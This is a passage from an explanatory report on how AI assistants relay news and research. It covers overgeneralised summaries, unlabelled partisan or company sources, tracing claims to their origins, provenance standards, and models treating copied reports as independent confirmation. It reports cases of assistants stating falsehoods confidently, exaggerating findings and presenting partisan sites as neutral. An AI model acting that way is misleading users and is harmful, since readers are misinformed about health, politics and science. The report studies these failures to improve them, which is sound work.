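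The study is good evidence that attribution drift happens even when the tool has the source text, but it can't show how often, because Hagar and colleagues didn't count it separately and covered only one topic. They found errors in 40% of answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% from NotebookLM, and they attribute the difference to NotebookLM's built-in citations. That is plausible, but the difference between 2 faulty answers out of 15 and 10 out of 25 could easily be chance. The researchers work at US universities, and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, supported the study.

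An over-confident tone affects the reader in much the same way, and the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* treats it as a separate failure. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", without saying whose judgement that was. Gemini denied that two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

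Adding a cautious phrase doesn't always help. After the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity reported the range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which makes a forecast sound like a death count awaiting confirmation. Gemini wrote that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", which keeps the uncertainty but omits the 35% probability that measured it.

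Assistants rarely declined to answer. In the broadcasters' study, they refused 17 of the 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Fewer refusals are welcome when the question is legitimate, and the broadcasters complained about several of the 17. But a BBC evaluator also faulted Gemini for giving a long explanation when a good journalist would have written that nobody knows yet.

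### Summaries that go further than the research

Assistants can exaggerate research much as press releases do. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. It tested ten models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee are university researchers with no evident commercial interest in the outcome.

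They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One trial concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

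Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the share rose with every recent model:

| Text | Share with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for summarising. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of generalised conclusions, and this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The safer conclusion is that Claude overgeneralised less than most models, rather than not at all.

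The paper's best-known result compares AI summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other doctors. The odds ratio was 4.85 (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract reports this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as shares, the same mistake the European Science-Media Hub made with the Cardiff figures. The difference can be large. The paper puts the odds for LLaMA 3.3 at 39 times those for the original abstracts, but LLaMA's share, 89%, is about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%.

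The human writers were also unusually careful. According to the paper, press officers have more reason to hype a finding, so the study doesn't show that assistants exaggerate more than press releases do. The study also counts any broader wording as an error, even if the evidence would justify it. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant relaying a claim, because readers take present-tense conclusions to apply more widely.

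Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its rate fell from 31% to 24%. Nobody has established why the instruction backfired, and current models may respond differently, so developers should test such an instruction before relying on it.

### Partisan and company sources without a label

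An answer can repeat its source exactly and still mislead if it leaves out who is behind the source. When asked what Nvidia is famous for, Gemini took half of its sources from Nvidia and praised the "exceptional performance" of the company's graphics cards. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, it cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay. A company or government website is a good source for what that company or government claims, as long as the answer attributes the claims to them.

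Interested parties can easily exploit the way AI assistants relay news, as an audit before the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots and published the results in *Politico* that September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site posing as a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often (70.8% of its answers), followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%).

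These figures have themselves been relayed several times, since Novaknown links most of them to other sites' summaries of the audit. They are consistent with each other. At 24 answers per chatbot, the seven rates add up to 81 of 168 answers, or 48.2%. The prompts involved twelve sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. The figures also don't include the model versions.

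NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in finding that labels are missing, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But reporters have found similar cases. Huo (2026) describes one in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that presents itself as a local news outlet. All 16 of the site's articles were about McCann, and NPR couldn't find out who ran it. Google's products avoided promoting the site's network, which suggests that the problem is at least partly avoidable.

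An assistant's choice of sources can also get worse quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes results from a *Washington Post* test involving the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Copilot cited the site in 75% of answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the newspaper's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

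Candidates can influence chatbots' answers openly, through their own websites. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a Missouri candidate, Dustin Lloyd, who published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website. Chatbots that had little information about him then began to connect his personal history with his policy goals. This was not deceptive, but a voter who reads such an answer needs to know that the candidate wrote the source.

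### Assistants compared with search engines

Assistants did better in a test of whether they would repeat outright falsehoods. For the NPR article on foreign propaganda, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and graded all the results.

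The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the story. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's debunked fewer than half.

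In one good example, ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. It said that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them.

The result is more credible because it runs against the interests of the people who produced it. NPR took part in the broadcasters' study and competes with chatbots for an audience, while NewsGuard sells protection against unreliable sources. The result may also reflect real progress since June 2025, when NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots. They debunked the false claim in 60% of 330 answers, gave false information in 28% and gave no real answer in 12%. However, the two tests used different false claims, and NPR names the products it tested in 2026 but not the models behind them.

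Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method, arguing that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. NPR had found state-aligned sources more often in Claude's failures than in its successes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, replied that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint. OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and calls for reliable sources. Meta said that it builds in protections at every stage. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, didn't respond.

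Google's point about useful context holds for some answers, but readers need that context early. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but does little for readers who must first scroll through the disinformation.

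Wack's research may explain why assistants can do well on foreign propaganda and badly on local elections. In a working paper that NPR describes, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of the kind of stories it tested, whereas a race for a House seat may attract few independent reports. Reliable sources are also scarce when a falsehood is new. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims.

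## Tracing a claim to its origin

Many of the errors that assistants pass on become obvious once someone opens the original document. Before attributing a claim to *Le Point*, for example, Meta AI could have searched the magazine's site and found no such report. Tracing a claim takes five steps:

1. Read the story for signs of where it came from.
2. Find the earliest version.
3. Open the origin.
4. Compare the claim with it on causal strength, species, population, certainty and caveats.
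5. Record anything that remains unchecked.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mainly the comparison in step 4, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on news stories.

### From the story to its origin

News stories usually carry some trace of their source:

| Sign | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agency credit | "AFP" in the byline or at the foot | The story is wire copy, and the agency's own version is closer to the origin. |
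| Dateline | "GENEVA (Reuters)" | The reporting was done in Geneva, by Reuters. |
| Joint byline | "By Jane Smith and agencies" | The story mixes the outlet's reporting with wire copy, and the reader can't tell which facts came from which. |
| "In a statement" | "The company said in a statement" | A written text exists, probably on the company's website. |
| Release boilerplate | An "About us" paragraph, a press contact, or the name of a release service such as PR Newswire | The page is probably the press release itself. |
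| Link | "A new study", with a link | The link may lead to the study or only to another story on the same site. |

Outlets apply these conventions unevenly, so a story without an agency credit may still be wire copy. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, note that popular articles very rarely link directly to the paper they cover. Without a link, the assistant has to search for the journal, a researcher's name or an unusual number from the story.

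To trace a claim to its origin, an assistant can check whether a page's author had the information first-hand, as researchers do about their own study. This is more reliable than picking the earliest page in the search results, because journals often give reporters a paper in advance on condition that they hold their stories until a set time. The paper, the press release and the first stories can then all appear within minutes of each other.

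When an assistant can't access the original paper, a press release is a better substitute than a general news story. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, used a language model to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news stories. Press releases and specialist science outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news outlets did. But press releases often overstate findings too, so the assistant should still check the paper if it can.

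An assistant should also read past the abstract. In the same data, journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts and overstate findings from sections on a study's limitations. Checking a claim against the abstract alone would miss those overstatements. The assistant should also check what a percentage is a share of, since the Reuters Institute's 4% stayed the same while its meaning changed.

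In the invented story, the assistant starts from the aggregator's headline, "An evening walk cures insomnia". The page credits a news agency, whose story quotes a statement from the university. The assistant finds the press release on the university's site, and the release names the journal. The journal's page has the abstract but charges for the full paper. Comparing the abstract with the release and the headline shows that the press office added the causal claim and the aggregator added the insomnia cure. The release also left out that the study was observational. The assistant can skip the fourteen news sites because they all credit the same agency. It records that it read only the abstract and couldn't check whether the researchers had allowed for differences in age or health.

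### When to trace and when to stop

Tracing a claim takes time and computing, so it is worth doing when it is likely to change the answer and a wrong answer would do harm. High stakes are one reason to trace, as when someone asks about a drug or is deciding how to vote. Surprise is another, because a claim that conflicts with what was already known is more likely to have changed as it was repeated. A third reason is that every report names the same source, since an error there would appear in all of them. A widely reported election date meets none of these conditions, and tracing it would almost never change the answer.

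The assistant can stop once it has compared the claim with the origin, or when nothing it might still find would change the answer. It also has to stop when going further would require a phone call. If it stops before reaching the origin, it should credit the last source it opened. An assistant that has read only a news agency's story about a study can say what the agency reported, but it has no basis for writing "according to the study".

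### Origins that are hard to open

When a paper is behind a paywall, a free copy may be available on a preprint server, in a university repository or on an author's website. For a medical trial, the public registry entry often lists the main outcome the researchers planned to measure, which helps the assistant spot spin that ignores a disappointing result. If only the abstract is available, the assistant can check the news story against it, but the abstract may also contain spin.

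An assistant can trace a story based on anonymous officials only as far as the newsroom that spoke to them. It can still note which newsroom that was, how many officials the newsroom cites, and whether they are described as having direct knowledge. These details often disappear when others repeat the story, so that "two officials briefed on the talks" becomes "officials". The assistant can also look for anyone who has since confirmed or denied the claim on the record.

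If a company announces that its new battery charges in five minutes and publishes no test results, the announcement is the origin of the claim. Reading it can confirm that the company made the claim, but not that the battery works as described. A listed company may have described the same product more cautiously in its filings to regulators, where false statements carry legal penalties.

An assistant may find the origin of a claim but miss that it has since been corrected or retracted. A news agency can correct its story while client sites keep the first version, so the assistant should look for the agency's latest version. For papers, it should check the journal's page and the Retraction Watch database, which lists retracted research. A retraction means the paper no longer counts as evidence for its claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. When a secondhand report doesn't match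 the origin, an archived copy of the original page can show whether the report misquoted it or accurately quoted an earlier version.

### Detecting exaggeration automatically

Most automatic fact-checking sorts claims into true and false. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that this misses the subtle changes common in science news. Wright instead proposes finding passages that report the same information, then measuring how it changed.

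Even the first task is difficult, because two passages can share most of their vocabulary and report different findings. Wright, Pei and colleagues had people rate how well the information matched in 3,600 pairs of passages, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). One pair was about the sweetener erythritol and fat around the waist. A standard text-similarity program scored it 0.88 out of 1, but people rated the match 1. Another pair, about antisocial behaviour in childhood, scored 0.38 from the program and 4.4 from the raters.

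For the second task, Wright and Augenstein used the Cardiff coders' judgements of causal claims to build a set of 663 pairs, each matching the main conclusion of a press release with that of the paper's abstract. The release's conclusion was stronger than the abstract's in 144 pairs, equally strong in 406 and weaker in 113. They then trained a small language model to classify the pairs by two methods. In the first, the model took both sentences and output a label. In the second, it graded the strength of each sentence separately, and the program compared the grades.

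The accuracy measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives each of the three labels equal weight, so a program can't do well by always choosing the most common one. A program that always answered "equally strong" would be right for 61% of the pairs but score only about 25. With little training data, direct labelling scored 47 and separate grading scored 57. Separate grading reached 61 when it had 4,500 graded sentences to learn from. The comparison favours separate grading somewhat, because the correct labels came from comparing two grades.

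A score of 61 is too low for an assistant to rely on. The test was also easier than real tracing, because the researchers had already picked out the sentences to compare. The model did worst on direct causal claims, such as when distinguishing "might increase" from "increases".

People disagree about these judgements too, which limits how accurate any program can appear. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had annotators with relevant degrees label 800 pairs of findings, each pairing one from a paper with one from a news story or tweet. The causal relation differed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, and the reported version was more general in 49%. But agreement between annotators was only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also labelled causation and certainty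 for each finding separately, so some of the apparent changes may come from two people reading the same wording differently.

Showing a newer model both texts side by side works better. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini which of two texts stated its main finding with more certainty. The model wasn't told which text was the original, and it judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first text. They compared its answers on 240 pairs with those of 129 people. The model's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, and it clearly beat an older program trained for the task. An assistant could reasonably use such a model to flag changes in certainty, though matching a typical person is a low standard here.

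The assistant should apply the same check to its own wording. When Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite scientific findings as newspaper sentences, the stated certainty changed in 44% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

An automatic checker can also wrongly flag accurate claims. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) tested whether language models could find fallacies in claims about research, and allowed them to answer that there were none. The models tended to find fallacies in correct claims as well. Those models are now old, but developers should still test a checker on faithful stories, because a useless checker that flags everything would still catch every exaggeration.

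### Linking each statement to a passage

Another approach is to have the assistant link every sentence it writes to the exact words that support it. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system that does this for summaries of several news articles:

1. A language model splits each article into single claims and copies out a supporting quotation for each.
2. An ordinary program finds the quotation in the article and stores its position. If it can't find a close match, it discards the claim.
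3. The system groups claims from different articles that state the same fact, and flags those that conflict.
4. The model writes the summary from selected groups, ending each sentence with their identifiers.
5. A second model checks each sentence against the passages it cites. The system repairs or deletes those that fail.

Because a program looks up the quotation, the model can't invent a link. Three annotators, who didn't know which system had produced which claim, judged 89% of the claims fully supported by the cited words and took 9 seconds on average to check one. For an ordinary model that cited whole passages, the figures were 68% and 31 seconds. Citing less text accounted for most of the time saved, since an earlier method that also cited short passages took 14 seconds.

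The system costs about eight times as much to run as the ordinary model and takes 65 seconds longer per summary. Guan estimates that it saves time overall once a reader checks about three claims, so it suits an editor better than someone skimming the news.

The quality of the sources also matters. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic links to source text on summaries written with GPT-3.5. The linked text fully supported 59% of sentences in summaries about disasters, which drew on tweets, Reddit posts and news. For summaries based on newswire or cybersecurity reports, the figure was at least 74%. The models are out of date, but breaking news still has the same mixture of sources.

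A sentence often contains several facts, and a reader may doubt only one. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight a phrase and search for the source text behind it. The system first rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", because otherwise it might link the phrase to a passage about somebody else.

### Why a correct link is not enough

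A working link shows only that the passage exists. The model may have misread it. In Guan's tests, 10% of the extracted claims were not supported by their own quotations, falling to 6% after filtering. Rewriting claims to make sense on their own introduced a wrong name, date or other detail in 12% of cases. The system can also match a quotation to the wrong place in the article or merge two claims that differ slightly. The model that checks for support also makes mistakes.

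Even when all of this goes right, the cited passage may be wrong. One set of articles in Guan's tests covered a drug recall. In one, the company blamed an impurity on an outside supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The ordinary model wrote that the impurity was "linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and cited the first article. The link was correct, but the summary didn't say that the claim came from the company, and it left out the investigators' finding. A reader who followed the link would have learned who made the claim, but not what the investigators found. Guan's system flagged the conflict, but in a larger test it flagged only 61% of the conflicts between sources.

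### Grading every relay

When the assistant can't open the original source, it has to judge the claim by the parties that passed it on. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes a method based on the study of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. These reports circulated through chains of named narrators, and Muslim scholars assessed each narrator's honesty and precision. Raja applies the same idea to AI systems in which several programs handle a claim in turn. Each source, program and model gets a grade for each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected.

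Under the *weakest-link rule*, a chain is only as reliable as its least reliable relay. In the walking example, the fourteen sites that copied the agency accurately can't make up for the university's press office. A chain with a missing step counts as weak, however reliable the known relays are. Independent chains can raise a claim's grade, within limits. The system also checks the content separately, because a reliable chain can pass on an error. If a claim from a reliable chain contradicts information the system already has, the system sends it to a human reviewer. If the system can't check the content, it may pass on a claim from a reliable chain with a caveat, but it holds a claim from a weaker chain for review.

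Raja tested the method on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, after deliberately corrupting some of them with changes such as swapped digits and reversed signs. The system blocked all 4,057 test claims that had passed through a relay graded "rejected". This shows only that the software follows the rule, not that the grades are right. The grading worked for three of the four programs that handled the text, but the worst, which corrupted 18% of what it handled, never received a grade. Raja attributes this to a shortage of examples, but that is hard to reconcile with the described setup, which assigned programs at random and should have given this one thousands.

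The system let through no corrupted claims, but it let through only 4.8% of claims in the main comparison and at most 10% with other settings, mostly because its content checker couldn't reach a verdict on ordinary prose. Raja therefore couldn't establish whether the system beats a simpler one that answers the same number of questions. The method has not been tested on naturally occurring errors, on news or in live use.

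More fundamentally, the weakest-link rule ignores the length of the chain. If each relay independently keeps a claim intact 90% of the time, the claim survives five relays only 59% of the time. Belem and colleagues found a similar build-up when a Claude model repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. The share of sentences that had become more certain rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. Raja accepts that repeated passes through the same relay should lower the grade, but the software doesn't yet do this.

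If an assistant can open the original source of a news claim, it can compare the claim with that source directly and doesn't need to know how reliable the outlets that relayed it usually are. Grading those outlets is best kept as a fallback, because it would take a track record for every outlet on every subject, and small local outlets would be the hardest to grade.

### Provenance standards for text

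Tracing a claim would be much easier if each story carried a machine-readable record of its sources. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a format for such records. It can show that one text quotes another, revises it or uses it as a primary source. Raja points out that PROV records the chain of sources but does not rate the sources in it. News agencies also have formats from the industry body IPTC, with fields for a story's sources and for whether the agency has withdrawn it. These fields help an assistant only if the outlet that republishes the story keeps them.

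The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has a standard for signed records. A cryptographic signature lets software confirm who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since. This suits photographs better than news text, because a photograph often circulates as the same file, while outlets constantly reword the stories they relay. Once an agency rewrites a university's press release, the university's signature no longer covers the words. A signature on the original release would still prove that the university issued it, which would help an assistant spot a forgery such as the fake *Le Point* video, but it would not reveal that the release had overstated the study.

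## Telling independent reports from copies

In the invented example about evening walks, fourteen news sites ran the agency's story without checking it. An assistant that searched for the claim would find fourteen pages that agree, but they amount to one source, because they would agree whether or not walking improves sleep. If fourteen reporters had each interviewed different sleep researchers, they could have gotten different answers, so their agreement would be much stronger evidence.

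Reports are *independent* if their authors gathered their information separately. Many newsrooms follow a *two-source rule*, which requires a reporter to have two independent sources before publishing a claim. The number of outlets that have published the claim doesn't matter, so the agency's fourteen clients would not satisfy the rule. An assistant that counts them as fourteen sources will be far too confident in the claim.

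### How much of the news is copied

Lewis and colleagues (2008) found that most articles in UK national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) took a random sample of 200,000 English-language online news articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. They used a program to search for nearly identical text at other outlets and found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles.

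The real share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies fell outside it. The program also misses stories that outlets reworded. Most groups of copies were small, with 7,550 of the 12,243 involving two outlets and 165 involving more than ten.

The researchers then labelled 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
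|---|---|
| Both ran the same news agency's story | 52 |
| Both belong to one owner, which shares content between its titles | 40 |
| Both licensed the same non-agency content, such as a column | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One republished the other as an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, such as identical login or paywall text | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other every time on whether one text depended on the other. The false matches don't undermine the 18.9% figure, which stayed the same when the researchers removed repeated page elements before comparing the texts.

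More than half of the genuine matches did not involve a news agency. An assistant that looks only for an agency credit would miss most matches, so it should also check who owns the outlets.

Common ownership can link outlets even when they share no text. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, tracked 1,364 US news websites from 2018 to 2026. Sites with the same owner overlapped about 20 times as much as expected by chance in their choice of events, and about 40 times as much in their front pages. These multiples are large partly because the overlap expected by chance is very small. Even when sites shared both an owner and a broadcast network, one site's choice of events accounted for only about 12% of the information in the other's. Coverage of an event by two sister sites is weaker evidence of its importance than coverage by two unrelated sites,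 but it doesn't show that the sister sites shared their reporting.

### Whether language models count copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues also tested how language models respond to copies. They used claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The four models, all now old, were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to answer whether a claim was true or false, and the table gives the share of 80 false claims that it accepted.

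| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table showing one original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
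| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so these figures measure how a model responds to the number and appearance of reports, not how well it detects lies. A model that allowed for copying would accept three identical copies about as often as one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 were far from doing this. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report.

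Acceptance did not always rise with the number of copies. With ten, it fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. Attributing the three identical copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News didn't help either, and phi4 accepted only 55% of the claims. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rivals may have looked suspicious.

According to the note, all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The note had little effect on the answers from Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true ones, although it had accepted most claims backed by a single report. It treated the note as a warning about the claim, when the note should only have made the three reports count as one.

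The available answers explain part of this. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report. "Unsure" is a sensible answer to one unverified story. An assistant that must call a claim true or false will handle shared sources worse than one that can say it is unsure.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added source names to the tables. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

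Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. On average, the repetition moved the answer by 30 percentage points. Attributing the second copy to a different user raised this only to 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still favoured the government's table, and adding the second name moved the answer by only 6 points. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

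Both studies tested Llama 3.2, with conflicting results. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, it accepted none of the claims when one outlet had supposedly published all three copies, so repetition alone had no effect. The difference may come from the task, since the model was asked about a single claim in one study and had to choose between two in the other.

Instructions helped only a little. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 models preferred some news outlets to others even when the stories had the same content, and that asking the models to disregard those preferences was largely ineffective.

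### Training a model to ignore repetition

Training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues used *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output, on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads two conflicting tables once each and gives a probability for each answer.
2. A trainable copy, the student, reads the same tables with one of them repeated.
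3. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to those the teacher gave without the repetition.
4. The student also practises on the unrepeated tables, so that it keeps the teacher's preferences between sources.

Training minimises 0.2 × KL(teacher on *U*, student on *U*) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on *U*, student on *R*), where *U* is the prompt without repetition and *R* is the prompt with it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Ignoring repetition therefore gets four times as much weight as preserving behaviour on ordinary prompts.

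The researchers combined this with a prompt that drew attention to credibility. When a government source competed with repeated, unsourced information, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points, a 79.2% reduction. The model's preference for the government source, measured without repetition, also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source that the student had not seen.

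This test used one small model, which chose between two answers about data in tables, and the method may work less well on news articles. The training also rewards the student for ignoring a repeated table but doesn't teach it to give more weight to a second source with its own evidence.

### Recognising a shared origin and acting on it

People also struggle to tell independent reports from copies, a problem that the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil named "the illusion of consensus" in 2019. Their participants failed to distinguish a true consensus, in which several sources reach a conclusion separately, from a false one, in which they all rely on the same source. Repetition also persuades people without any appearance of consensus. In studies that Schuster and colleagues cite, people judged a statement more accurate after a single repetition, whether it was true or false. An assistant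 that lists fourteen outlets beneath a claim may therefore mislead its readers even if it has weighed the evidence correctly.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* that a model can identify two medical research reports as sharing an origin and still count them twice. One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, instructs reviewers to link the papers from each study and treat each study as one unit.

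In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read a paper from the STRIVE trial supporting the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. When asked which of two other papers was independent, it correctly chose one from a separate trial over a later analysis of STRIVE in all ten attempts. But when the researchers, in separate conversations, gave it the first paper and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration all five times. The same thing happened with claims about asthma and kidney disease.

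GPT-5.5 never counted exact repeats as new evidence. It made mistakes only when the second paper had its own title and content. Similarly, when two outlets write up the same press release, their stories often have different headlines and content.

GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when each paper was labeled with its trial's identifier and the model was told to group the evidence by trial. On two further medical claims, the error fell from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to trials that really were independent. Small models from the Qwen and Gemma families made the error every time, even with the grouping. The test of shared origin covered only five medical claims, with repeated attempts at each, which is enough to show that the gap exists but not how common it is.

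*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found a similar gap in logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

Some models take account of where reports come from when the text states it explicitly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which observers disagreed and messengers passed on their records. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of answers favouring one side by 2 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same record changed it by 6. Giving the second messenger a separate record changed it by 59. Switching from a shared to a separate record changed the share by 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

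These models did much better than Llama 3.2 and phi4, probably in part because the scenarios explained which record each messenger carried. News stories seldom make this clear. But in another part of the same benchmark, whether reports had separate origins changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by less than 1 point. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that accounts for independence in one setting will do so in another.

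### When a second report adds evidence

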